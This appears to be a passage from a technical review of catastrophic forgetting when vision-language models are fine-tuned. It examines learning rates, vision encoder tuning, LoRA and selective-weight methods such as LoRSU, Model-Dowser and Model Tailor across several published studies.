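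The contradiction also appears in an earlier draft, *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, and the version published in March 2026 doesn't resolve it. The main table's column is probably mislabeled. In a separate comparison of models, the same training raised accuracy on the *familiar* question about *new* images from 86.80% to 87.87%, a gain of 1.07 points that matches the disputed figure almost exactly. If the column is mislabeled, all of it measures how well the models name flowers, cars and other objects, and the 9.90-point loss after tuning the encoder at the higher rate is a loss of visual recognition outside ImageNet. The 10.40-point loss is the more credible figure for ImageWikiQA, since the rest of the paper's argument depends on it.

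To find out why the model failed, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object in the picture. A question about the habitat of a pictured toucan might then include both "toucan" and "rainforest" as options. The name correctly describes the picture but doesn't answer the question.

| ImageWikiQA accuracy (%) | Usual wrong options | Class name among the wrong options |
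|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.25 | 42.05 |
| After training on ImageNet | 42.95 | 5.55 |

The original model sometimes chose the object's name instead of the correct answer. The tuned model did this so often that it scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have recognized the object. Li and colleagues call this task-specific overfitting, meaning that the model has learned to classify the picture regardless of the question.

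*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of the early LLaVA models, found a similar failure. After three passes through one image-classification dataset, the models wrote text related to that dataset instead of responding to the prompt. Number-token bias is comparable, but it changes which words the model writes, whereas the ImageNet model still writes an acceptable letter. Counting unusual tokens in the ImageNet model's answers would therefore not reveal the problem.

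The distractor test shows the habit clearly but doesn't fully explain the original loss. The usual options presumably don't include the class name, so the model can't have lost 10.40 points by choosing it. The model may have preferred whichever option was most closely associated with the name, or it may have become worse at recalling facts. Published accuracies alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

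It is also unclear whether familiar images trigger the habit. Li and colleagues argue that the model processes a familiar picture automatically, leaving its overtrained language side to determine the answer. But ImageWikiQA is the only dataset in its part of the comparison, and its questions also differ from MMMU's. They concern a single object with an obvious name, while many questions in a broad benchmark like MMMU give the model nothing to classify. Fact questions about flowers or cars would separate the two explanations, since those images are new to the model but still show an object it could classify.

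### Mixing in other questions

If the model ignores the question because every training question was the same, varied questions should help. Li and colleagues replaced half of the training examples with another dataset, keeping the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and the number of steps at 80,000. They tried three:

- Flowers102, which has new pictures but the same naming question, barely improved ImageWikiQA accuracy.
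- OCR-VQA, which requires the model to read text in images, helped more.
- LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions and answers, helped most.

New pictures alone did little and new kinds of questions did much more, which supports the researchers' explanation. The added pictures didn't have to come from ImageNet. The researchers also trained a model on half as much ImageNet data with nothing added, to check that the improvement didn't come merely from seeing fewer naming questions.

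They then varied the share of LLaVA-665K from 0% to 70%. As the share rose to 50%, ImageWikiQA accuracy improved markedly, while ImageNet accuracy stayed within about one point of its value at 0%. Raising the share to 70% did not improve ImageWikiQA accuracy further.

Li and colleagues describe the remedy as adding a small amount of general data, but that data makes up half of the examples in 80,000 steps of 16, or 640,000 examples, nearly the whole LLaVA-665K collection. This adds little work for a group that already has the data and is training for this long anyway, but it would be a larger burden for a hospital with a few thousand private images. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately exclude the remedy from their main comparisons.

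The result fits Chen and colleagues' partial success with rewritten answer styles and Minder and colleagues' finding that mixing in unrelated text weakened the constant shift. In each case, the training did less to push the model toward one kind of answer everywhere. General data may also refresh old skills by training them directly, and we can't tell from the ImageWikiQA scores how much each effect contributes.

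### Five domains in sequence

Li and colleagues next tested whether simple training settings were enough for a sequence of tasks. They used the benchmark from *MLLM-CL* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which LLaVA-1.5 7B learns about satellite images, pathology, driving scenes, school science and stock charts, in that order. The training sets range from about 23,000 to 60,000 examples.

Zhao and colleagues had concluded that tasks this different conflict when they share weights. They found that a model learned science poorly after training on driving, and that longer training didn't fully fix this. Their method, MR-LoRA, trains a separate LoRA adapter for each domain and uses a second copy of the model, tuned on 20 stored examples per domain, to pick the adapter for each question.

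Li and colleagues kept a single set of weights. In one version they trained a new LoRA adapter for each domain and merged it into the model before the next. In the other they tuned the language model directly at $10^{-6}$. (The medical paper, which contains the same results, specifies that the projector was trainable too and the encoder was not.) These are the accuracies after the last domain, with the mean calculated from them:

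| Method | Satellite | Pathology | Driving | Science | Stocks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 | 34.9 |
| LoRA, as run by Zhao and colleagues | 26.75 | 25.76 | 0.79 | 18.69 | 70.44 | 28.5 |
| L2P, which trains prompts for a frozen model | 63.82 | 34.63 | 22.96 | 38.58 | 92.98 | 50.6 |
| LoRA with merging | 77.20 | 58.97 | 51.43 | 47.44 | 90.24 | 65.1 |
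| Language model at $10^{-6}$ | 79.10 | 61.22 | 52.36 | 50.52 | 91.29 | 66.9 |
| MR-LoRA, with stored examples | 79.87 | 62.71 | 51.89 | 52.48 | 89.69 | 67.3 |

With a low learning rate, tuning one shared language model came within half a point of the method with separate adapters. Its satellite accuracy rose from 77.06% to 79.10% over the later stages. A model with shared weights can therefore retain these domains. The low rate did slightly reduce initial accuracy on satellite images, since the ordinary LoRA run reached 80.72% before it forgot them.

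The comparison is limited evidence about the effect of learning rate. The two LoRA runs differ by 37 points, but if Li and colleagues followed the benchmark's recipe exactly, as they say they did, the learning rate can't explain the gap. They took the weaker run's scores from Zhao and colleagues instead of repeating the run, so the gap could come from merging the adapters, different software or something else in the setup. They also report no run on this benchmark that tuned the language model at a higher rate.

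Answer format probably accounts for some of the gap. The weaker LoRA run scored 0.79% on driving, compared with 15.59% for the original model. Some driving questions need answers such as "Two trailers are parked", while the stock questions that came last have only lettered or yes-or-no answers.

The benchmark may be too easy. *Is Our Benchmark Enough?*, a 2026 analysis, found that a simple method with no training could choose the right adapter as well as MR-LoRA's elaborate one. The simple method compares each input's features with a typical example of each domain. Satellite images and stock charts look very different, so a model can easily learn to respond differently to each. The scores also cover only the five trained domains. *MCITlib* (2025), a software library for such experiments, pairs these kinds of scores with general benchmarks because a method can preserve performance on the tasks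 in its training sequence while damaging the model's original abilities.

The same recipe did cause forgetting on a harder sequence of tasks. In the medical paper, LLaVA-1.5 was fine-tuned on pathology, surgery, blood cells and radiology in turn. By the end, pathology accuracy had fallen from 61.17% to 54.54% when the language model was tuned directly, and from 68.85% to 53.58% with merged LoRA adapters. LoRA therefore produced better pathology accuracy at first, but it led to more forgetting and finished about one point lower.

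Direct tuning lost 6.6 points on pathology, 4.7 of them in the radiology stage, the only one that required written captions. LoRA's blood-cell accuracy also dropped by 8.8 points in that stage. Small steps thus reduced the damage from a change of answer format but did not prevent it.

### Do learning rates explain the component results?

The two groups' results differ most on the encoder. On ImageNet, tuning the encoder at the low rate gained 10.9 points, nearly as much as the 11.3 from tuning the language model. On LLaVA-OneVision, Zhu and colleagues found that tuning the encoder gained less than a third as much as tuning the language model. They had given the encoder a lower learning rate, which may explain the smaller gain.

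Zhu and colleagues trained the encoder at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, twice the one that worked on ImageNet, so the length of training is a more likely explanation than the learning rate. Their closest task to ImageNet, naming birds, has 5,994 examples and took about 190 steps, compared with 80,000 for ImageNet. The tasks also differ. An ImageNet question lists the possible names, so better vision may be all the model needs, whereas a clock question requires it to turn the position of two hands into a time. On Qwen2.5-VL, where Zhu and colleagues trained every part at the same rate, training only the vision side improved bird naming almost as much as training the whole model. How much an encoder can learn evidently depends on the task, the model and the amount of training, so neither study's figure applies to encoders in general.

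Training length also gives a rough check on whether large steps caused the forgetting. Li and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each gradient so that a weight usually moves by about the learning rate or less at each step. The learning rate times the number of steps is therefore a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. The table is based on the assumption that Zhu and colleagues used a similar optimizer, as is standard for these models. All runs start from the original model and train on one task.

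| Task and weights updated | Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Loss on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, language model | $10^{-5}$ | 80,000 | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet, language model | $10^{-6}$ | 80,000 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, encoder | $10^{-5}$ | 80,000 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Birds, language model | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | about 190 | 0.0009 | 0.0 |
| Counting, language model | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | about 1,130 | 0.006 | 7.7 |
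| Clocks, encoder | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 360 | 0.0007 | 11.9 |

In the counting run, each weight could move only about a fourteenth as far as in the gentle ImageNet run, yet the model lost five times as many points. In the clock run, the limit was about a thousand times lower than in the faster encoder run on ImageNet, yet the loss was four times as large. The exact ratios mean little because the models and tests differ, and Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks include charts and documents that need different answer formats. But differences this large make it unlikely that oversized steps are the main reason training on counting and clocks did so much harm. They support Li and colleagues' other claim, that narrow training data matter. A lower learning rate might also have reduced these losses, but Zhu and colleagues report only one rate per component on each model.

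The learning rate is a weaker explanation for the differences between components within the language model. Zhu and colleagues used the same rate for attention, MLP and gate-and-up tuning on each model, so the differences among those recipes can't come from the nominal rate. On Qwen2.5-VL that rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the rate that caused the 33.64-point loss on the smaller Qwen model. At that rate, tuning the whole language model caused heavy forgetting, as Li and colleagues would expect, but tuning only the attention weights did not.

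Training fewer weights could also shorten the total update, even at the same learning rate. If each weight moves by a similar amount, the length of the update grows with the square root of the number of weights trained. On LLaVA-OneVision, tuning the whole language model would then move it $\sqrt{6.5/0.82} \approx 2.8$ times as far as attention tuning, roughly as if attention tuning used a rate of $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. This could explain some of attention tuning's advantage.

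The same calculation explains little of the wide gap in held-out losses between full MLP tuning and gate-and-up tuning, because full MLP tuning would move the model only $\sqrt{5.7/3.8} \approx 1.2$ times as far. Li and colleagues never split the language model into attention and MLP weights, so we can't tell from their results whether this gap would persist at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. It might disappear simply because no recipe forgets much at that rate. To test whether the choice of matrices still matters when each set has a suitable learning rate, researchers could tune each set at several rates and compare the runs at equal accuracy on the new task.

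## What happens to the vision encoder when it is tuned

A VLM can get worse at questions about pictures because its encoder has changed or because its language model has, and benchmark scores for the whole model don't show which. Researchers have separated these causes by freezing the encoder while tuning the rest, and by testing a tuned encoder on its own.

### Forgetting with a frozen encoder

A VLM can lose visual skills even when its encoder doesn't change. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the 2023 study of early LLaVA models, kept the encoder frozen and tuned the models on one image-classification dataset at a time: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a small subset of ImageNet. Some runs trained only the projector, a single linear layer in those models, while others also trained LoRA adapters in the language model. Early in training,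 accuracy rose even on the datasets the model wasn't training on. By the end of three passes through the data, it had risen on the trained dataset but fallen on others.

Even before this extra training, most of the open VLMs in the study classified pictures less accurately than their own encoders did alone, partly because the two answer differently. An encoder of this type compares the picture's vector with a vector for each class name, so it always picks exactly one class. The VLMs had to write the class name, and sometimes they listed several classes or described the picture instead.

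A vision encoder can also lose old abilities when it is tuned. The same study tuned the image encoder of CLIP, an image-text matching model, with no text-generating model attached. After 15 passes through the training dataset, accuracy on that dataset was close to 99%, but accuracy on the other datasets had fallen.

### Why encoder changes spread

Changing a matrix in layer 20 of the language model affects only layers 20 to 28, but changing the encoder affects the image vectors that all 28 layers work with. Only questions without images are sure to be unaffected, because they don't use the encoder. The same encoder weights process every kind of picture, so an update that helps with birds can also alter the vectors for charts.

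A changed encoder can lower scores in two ways. It may no longer distinguish things it once could, so that information is lost. Or it may still distinguish them but arrange the vectors differently, so that a projector and language model trained on the old arrangement no longer process them correctly. Retraining the projector and language model can fix the second problem but not the first. Either problem could have caused the collapse in LLaVA-NeXT's scores when Zhu and colleagues tuned its vision side.

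### Testing encoders after training

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the encoders directly in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They built VLMs from SigLIP 2 encoders and Qwen2.5 language models and trained all the weights on about 3 million varied instruction examples. They then trained each model on 20,000 more examples with either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

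Afterwards they detached the vision components, froze them and trained small classifiers, called probes, on their output. One probe named the object in an ImageNet photograph, and the other did segmentation, labeling each patch of a scene by the kind of thing it showed. They ran the same tests on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL after supervised fine-tuning and after GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each question.

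| Model | Last training stage | ImageNet probe (%) | Segmentation probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 Large with Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervised | 48.53 | 30.18 |
| SigLIP 2 Large with Qwen2.5-1.5B | DPO | 50.51 | 30.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Supervised | 52.01 | 33.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | GRPO | 53.94 | 35.54 |

The supervised encoders did worse than the DPO encoders on every probe, but this doesn't show that supervised training damaged them. The comparison has no scores from before the last stage, so both methods may have improved the encoders, with DPO improving them more. Supervised training also used five times DPO's learning rate. There was a similar gap in the GRPO comparison, which kept the other settings the same, so the learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation.

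ImageNet accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how useful an encoder is inside a VLM. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained encoders for different lengths of time before joining them to a language model. Longer training raised ImageNet accuracy but not the finished models' average score on visual questions.

The size of the language model attached during training also affects the encoder. After DPO, an encoder trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher on the ImageNet probe than the same encoder trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Song and colleagues suggest that larger language models produce more informative gradients for the encoder.

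### Attaching a tuned encoder to a new language model

In a more practical test, Song and colleagues froze each tuned and original encoder, joined it to a fresh Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained the new model on 737,000 instruction examples. They averaged each model's scores over 16 benchmarks.

| Encoder | Original | After supervised training | After training that ended with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
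| SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Here the supervised encoders beat the originals. The smaller SigLIP 2 gained most on reading text and charts, where its score rose from 46.6 to 52.2. Supervised training can evidently make an encoder more useful, even to a language model it wasn't trained with.

The tuned encoder may not account for all of the gain, because the first layer of the tuned projector was kept with it. With a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, keeping that layer raised the average from 42.9 to 45.2. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tuned SigLIP 2 encoder with an entirely new projector scored 52.4, no better than the original encoder. This result may be a labeling error, since its four category scores are the same as the original encoder's but in different columns.

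The 2026 workshop paper *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* found lasting harm instead. Its researchers tuned Qwen2-VL on a spatial reasoning task, isolated the encoder and retrained with it. The encoder from supervised fine-tuning still did worse than the original, while the one from GRPO did about as well. Retraining should have largely fixed a mere mismatch with the language model, so the supervised encoder had probably lost some useful visual information. Longer retraining might have recovered it, and the paper's abstract claims only that its own procedure did not.

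The breadth of the training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues trained their encoders on millions of varied examples, while the workshop paper's encoder was trained on one narrow task. The SigLIP encoders also had more to gain because they had never been trained as part of a VLM, whereas Qwen2-VL's encoder already had. Fine-tuning a finished model on a single task is much closer to the workshop paper's experiment, so that paper's result is the more relevant warning, although it covers only one model and one task.

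### Freezing or training the encoder during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the broad training that teaches a newly assembled VLM to answer questions. Early recipes often froze the encoder at this stage, and many later ones train it. Song and colleagues compared the two using the smaller SigLIP 2 encoder and Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Benchmark group | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
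| General questions | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Text and charts | 46.6 | 51.1 |
| Questions that depend on visual detail | 50.6 | 53.1 |
| Knowledge | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Average | 52.4 | 54.5 |

Most of the benefit was on tasks that need fine detail. SigLIP 2 was trained to match whole images with short texts, which rarely requires encoding every number on a chart. Knowledge questions, which depend more on the language model, hardly improved.

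The benefit disappeared when the encoder had already been through VLM training. The version that finished with DPO scored 55.6 when frozen and 55.2 when trained further. The difference could be noise, but the result suggests that an encoder already trained in a VLM gains little from more of the same training. Most people who fine-tune a recent open VLM start with an encoder like that.

We can learn little about forgetting from this comparison, because the new model had no earlier visual skills to lose and its training data covered many kinds of question. The sign-language and EmbeddingGemma results described earlier also compare frozen and trained encoders, but they too measure only the skill gained.

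### Updating a few encoder weights from a few examples

Panos, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models*, developed a method called LoRSU for adapting an encoder with little data. It first computes the gradient of the loss on the new examples. In each encoder layer, it then gives every attention head $i$ a score:

$$s_i = \sum_{m,l} \left[ \big(G_q^{(i)}[m,l]\big)^2 + \big(G_k^{(i)}[m,l]\big)^2 + \big(G_v^{(i)}[m,l]\big)^2 \right]$$

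Here $G_q^{(i)}$, $G_k^{(i)}$ and $G_v^{(i)}$ are the gradients for the head's query, key and value matrices, and the sum runs over all their entries. A high score means small changes to the head would reduce the new loss quickly. LoRSU trains LoRA adapters on the highest-scoring heads, usually two per layer. In the first matrix of each MLP block, it updates only the weights with the largest squared gradients.

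LoRSU freezes the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix, the two that write to the encoder's running vector. In this respect, it resembles gate-and-up tuning in the language model. Panos and colleagues don't report a run with either matrix unfrozen, so it's unclear whether freezing them contributes to the method's success.

LoRSU was tested on LLaVA-1.5, whose vision encoder comes from CLIP. Each dataset was split into five sessions with different classes or categories, and the encoder was tuned on them in sequence. Tests after the last session measured the gain on the target dataset and the average change on other visual datasets.

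Unrestricted encoder tuning can badly reduce accuracy, even on the dataset used for tuning. On a satellite image dataset, full encoder tuning lowered accuracy by 10.3 points in the 5-shot setting, 24.9 in the 20-shot setting and 41.4 in the 50-shot setting, while LoRSU raised it by 6.8, 6.6 and 7.0 points. Later training sessions probably overwrote what the encoder had learned about earlier classes. In the 50-shot setting, ordinary LoRA on the encoder had a backward transfer of −27.8, compared with −0.5 for LoRSU.

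Those runs used CLIP's loss, which trains the encoder to match each image with a text description and doesn't involve the language model. Panos and colleagues also tried the usual loss on the VLM's answers. The averages below are calculated from their 50-shot results on eight datasets.

| Part tuned | Method | Loss | Gain on target dataset | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | LoRA | Answer | +5.3 | −0.1 |
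| Encoder | LoRA | Answer | +4.2 | −5.3 |
| Encoder | LoRSU | Answer | +9.3 | −1.1 |
| Encoder | LoRA | Image–text matching | +1.9 | −5.6 |
| Encoder | LoRSU | Image–text matching | +6.0 | −0.4 |
| Both | LoRA | Answer | +6.4 | −1.0 |

Panos and colleagues argue that updating the encoder is more effective and more stable than updating the language model. The first two rows don't support this as a general rule. With LoRA and the same loss, tuning the encoder taught the model slightly less than tuning the language model and caused much more forgetting. Encoder tuning has the advantage only with LoRSU, so the advantage must come largely from how LoRSU restricts the update. However, the other datasets all involve images. A test of text-only skills would favor encoder tuning because it leaves the language model unchanged.

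The choice of loss mattered most for questions that require more than recognition. On a test of spatial relations, LoRSU gained 2.3 points with the matching loss and 23.4 with the answer loss. On hateful memes, it gained 0.3 and 12.2 points, respectively. Tuning the encoder can therefore improve a frozen language model's answers to such questions, but only if training includes that language model. The matching loss needs about 25 times less computation.

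A small average loss can also hide a large loss on one dataset. To compare ways of choosing heads, the researchers trained on traffic signs and then measured accuracy on satellite images. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points when LoRSU chose heads by gradient, 18.1 when it chose them at random and 19.6 when it updated all of them. Even the smallest of these losses is far larger than the 1.3-point average loss across other datasets after traffic-sign training.

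### Freezing the weights that matter most to existing outputs

Whereas LoRSU trains the weights that matter to the new task, *Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) freezes those that matter to the model's present outputs. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size, the strength of the signal reaching it and the sensitivity of the output to the unit it feeds. To score the encoder, the researchers fed it random images whose color values had the same average and spread as ImageNet's. They then trained only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights.

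This experiment trained the encoder and all 32 language-model layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B to caption everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the caption score and the average score on six other tests, so it's low if either is low. The runs without encoder tuning come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

| Weights updated | Other tests | Caption score | Combined score |
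|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.0 | 40.3 | 48.5 |
| Whole language model | 4.5 | 101.5 | 8.5 |
| Whole language model and encoder | 7.1 | 101.8 | 13.3 |
| Selected 10% of the language model | 59.0 | 120.8 | 79.3 |
| Selected 10% of the language model and encoder | 59.3 | 122.2 | 79.9 |

In the Model-Dowser experiment, adding a sparse encoder update did little harm. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet objects, it raised accuracy on the new task from 88.6 to 90.9, while the average on the other tests fell from 55.8 to 55.5. The difference between 79.9 and 13.3 is not strong evidence that Model-Dowser protects the encoder, because full tuning of the language model alone had already destroyed almost all performance on the other tests, and adding the encoder made the result slightly better.

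The experiment doesn't test whether the scoring method matters for the encoder. In the language model, training a random 10% of the weights gave a combined COCO score of 79.1, almost the same as the 79.3 from careful selection. Training a random subset of the encoder's weights would show whether training fewer weights is enough. A lower learning rate also limits the change, and it prevented most of the encoder's forgetting in the ImageNet runs by Li and colleagues.

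### When the encoder is worth changing

If the encoder produces the same vectors for two pictures, tuning the encoder is the only way to make the existing VLM tell them apart, because the projector and language model receive the same input for both. More often, the vectors contain the detail, but it is faint or hard to use, and either the encoder or the parts after it can learn to compensate.

Panos and colleagues designed a test that separates unfamiliar images from unfamiliar ideas. One dataset contains frames of activities such as cooking or reading, taken by low-resolution cameras in older people's homes, with the faces blurred. The other contains clear computer-generated pictures of the same activities. The figures are accuracies in percent.

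| Part tuned | LLaVA-1.5, camera frames | LLaVA-1.5, clear pictures | MiniGPT-v2, camera frames | MiniGPT-v2, clear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 91.1 | 62.9 | 83.6 |
| Language model and projector | 73.3 | 88.5 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| Encoder | 75.5 | 91.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 already recognized the activities in clear pictures, so its difficulty was with the camera frames. Tuning the encoder gave the best accuracy on those frames without loss on clear pictures. But tuning the language model and projector with the encoder frozen gave about 90% of that gain, so the encoder's original vectors must have contained most of the necessary detail. The same must be true for clock reading on LLaVA-OneVision, because accuracy improved greatly when Zhu and colleagues tuned only the language model.

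Before tuning the encoder, one can train a small probe on its frozen output to check whether that output already contains the information the new task needs. If the probe does well, the information is available and tuning the language side may be enough. If it does badly, tuning the encoder is more likely to be worth the risk, although a simple probe can miss detail that a language model could extract. None of these studies tested whether probe accuracy predicts which part to tune.

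Models without a separate encoder have no vision module to freeze, because the same network processes images and language. Brown and colleagues found that such models do worse on visual questions, but that adding vision-only weights to the network's early layers works about as well as a separate encoder. Engineers could freeze or tune those weights much as they do an encoder, but Brown and colleagues did not test how much forgetting that would cause.

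## Updating selected weights, layers or low-rank adapters

Freezing whole components is a coarse way to limit what fine-tuning changes. Engineers can also update every weight but penalize or shrink the change, train small additions to frozen weights, or update only selected weights. Zhu and colleagues compared four such methods with attention tuning and gate-and-up tuning. They applied all four to the MLP blocks of LLaVA-OneVision and trained on the five tasks in the default order. The scores below were measured after the last task, and the speeds were measured on four H100 GPUs.

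| Method | Target average | Held-out average | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.9 | 76.4 | |
| Full MLP tuning | 72.0 | 72.8 | 1.44 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 | 1.27 |
| Added experts | 69.8 | 75.4 | 0.44 |
| Weight averaging | 70.3 | 75.9 | not reported |
| Distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 | 0.81 |
| Attention projections | 66.6 | 76.5 | 1.46 |
| Gate and up matrices | 73.4 | 76.2 | 1.45 |

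### Distillation, averaging and added experts

Distillation, also called "learning without forgetting", penalizes changes in the model's output. Before each stage, the researchers save a frozen copy of the current model. They then train on the correct answers as usual, but add a term to the loss that grows as the new probabilities move away from the copy's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{z^{\text{old}}_j}{\tau}\right) \Big\|\; \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{z^{\text{new}}_j}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

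Here $z_j$ contains the token scores at position $j$ of the answer, and $S$ is a random sample of up to 1,000 positions. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 and the temperature $\tau$ was 2. Dividing the scores by two flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens count for more in the penalty. For example, a 90–10 split between two tokens becomes 75–25. The factor $\tau^2$ offsets the weaker gradients caused by this division.

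The method needs no old data, because it computes the penalty on the new task's pictures and questions. During counting training, it keeps the model near its old probabilities on counting questions and protects captioning only indirectly, through the weights that both tasks share. Small shifts can also add up over a sequence of tasks, because each copy comes from the previous stage rather than the original model. Zhu and colleagues say, without giving scores, that distillation prevented forgetting better than replaying examples from earlier target tasks.

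Weight averaging leaves training alone and shrinks the change afterwards:

$$W^{(\beta)} = (1-\beta)\,W_{\text{original}} + \beta\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, every weight keeps 30% of its change. The researchers tested the averaged model but started the next stage from the unaveraged one. Compared with full MLP tuning, averaging raised the held-out score by 3.1 points and lowered the target average by only 1.7. Clock accuracy fell from 74.0% to 62.2%, while counting and text reading improved. The averaged model lost 0.5 points on the held-out score, while full MLP tuning lost 3.6. This roughly fits the curvature argument from the discussion of learning rates, which predicts that 30% of the change does 9% of the damage, or about 0.3 points.

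The third method adds capacity. It copies every MLP block, freezes the original and trains the copy, so that each layer has two "experts". A small gating network $g$ decides how much each one contributes to the output:

$$\mathrm{output} = g_1(x)\,E_{\text{original}}(x) + g_2(x)\,E_{\text{new}}(x)$$

All five tasks share one new expert. The model grows from 8.0 to 13.7 billion weights and trains at less than a third of the speed of attention tuning. The held-out average dropped by one point even though the original MLP blocks were intact, presumably because the gate sent some held-out questions through the new expert.

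Gate-and-up tuning has the highest target average and needs none of these extra mechanisms. But it leads distillation by only 2.4 points on the target tasks and 0.3 on the held-out benchmarks, which are small margins for a single run with one task order. Averaging also benefited from extra tuning, because Zhu and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ and reported the best.

The bigger weakness is the choice of order. The default order was mild for LLaVA-OneVision, and Zhu and colleagues published no results for the four methods in the harsher orders, so we don't know how well distillation or averaging would have worked in those.

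Training fewer weights hardly saved any time. Attention tuning updates a seventh as many weights as full MLP tuning but ran only about 1% faster, because each example still passes through the whole model. Distillation is slower because a frozen copy of the model must also process each example, and this copy doubles the number of weights in memory.

### Why LoRA can forget badly

LoRA trained the fewest parameters, about 0.5 billion, and finished last on both averages. It limited the loss from counting, after which its held-out average was 75.6, compared with 72.2 for full MLP tuning. In the clock stage, it lost 3.7 points, more than the 2.9 that full MLP tuning lost, and its document score fell from 84.4 to 74.1. It also learned much less from that stage, reaching 33.7% on clocks, compared with 74.0% for full MLP tuning.

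Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in a medical study, *Sparse Spectral LoRA*. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on questions about photographs of the retina, then on pathology questions, and retested it on the first set. With ordinary LoRA, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on the retina questions. With MoELoRA, which spreads the learning over several adapters, it lost more than 20%.

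The paper's own method, MedQwen, lost about 5%. It splits each original weight matrix into non-overlapping slices by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts ordered by strength. Each of eight adapters starts from a different slice, and a router activates two of them for each token. New data can then change some adapters while leaving others mostly unchanged. In further tests on four datasets in several orders, MedQwen's losses stayed below 5%.

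The size of the LoRA loss probably depends on the setup. The sequential training made 15 passes through the data, while Zhu and colleagues made one, and the two medical datasets may also call for different kinds of answers. Li and colleagues trained LoRA for 80,000 steps on ImageNet, and the model lost only 3 points on new questions about new images. Chen and colleagues' LoRA runs on the CoIN tasks lost nearly 29 points in backward transfer. The results for LoRA are too mixed to treat it as protection against forgetting.

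The mathematics gives no reason to expect such protection. LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, and it sets no limit on how far the matrix moves along them. The simplest case is a change of rank one, $\Delta W = c\,b\,a$, where $b$ is a column of numbers, $a$ is a row and $c$ is a scale. For an input $x$, the output changes by

$$x\,\Delta W = c\,(x \cdot b)\,a$$

Training sets the scale $c$, which has no fixed upper limit. If $b$ is (1, 0), the inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) both have their outputs moved by $3c\,a$, although the inputs differ. If direction $a$ makes digits more likely and $b$ picks up something that all inputs share, a single rank-one change can push every caption towards numbers. The constant shifts that Palit and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues measured have this form. A low-rank update can therefore still cause the kind of drift that Zhu and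 colleagues blame for forgetting.

The scaling factor in front of the two thin matrices, $s = \alpha/r$, matters as well. Manzari and colleagues show that a training step changes the full matrix as if its gradient were

$$\tilde{g} = s^2\left(BB^\top g + g\,A^\top A\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient under full fine-tuning. For given $A$ and $B$, doubling $s$ makes this effective gradient four times as large. In their experiments, values between 4 and 16 worked best, and much larger ones made training unstable. Two LoRA runs of the same rank can therefore move a model by very different amounts.

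Learning rates complicate the comparison on LLaVA-OneVision. Zhu and colleagues list a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the language model and no separate one for LoRA. According to Manzari and colleagues, common practice is around $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. If LoRA was also trained at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, that could explain why it learned so little about clocks, but it would hardly explain why it forgot so much.

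### Picking weights after training: Model Tailor

In their survey, Huang and colleagues use the term "selective tuning" for methods that update only some of the existing weights. Some choose these weights before or during training, and others choose them after.

An early method for VLMs chose them afterwards. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tailor*, fine-tuned a model normally, kept about 10% of the tuned weights and returned the rest to their original values:

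$$W = M \odot (W_{\text{tuned}} + C) + (1 - M) \odot W_{\text{original}}$$

The mask $M$ marks the weights to keep. Two scores decide which ones those are. The first is how far the weight moved, and the second estimates how much the new task's loss would rise if the weight went back:

$$s_m = \frac{(w_m^{\text{tuned}} - w_m^{\text{original}})^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

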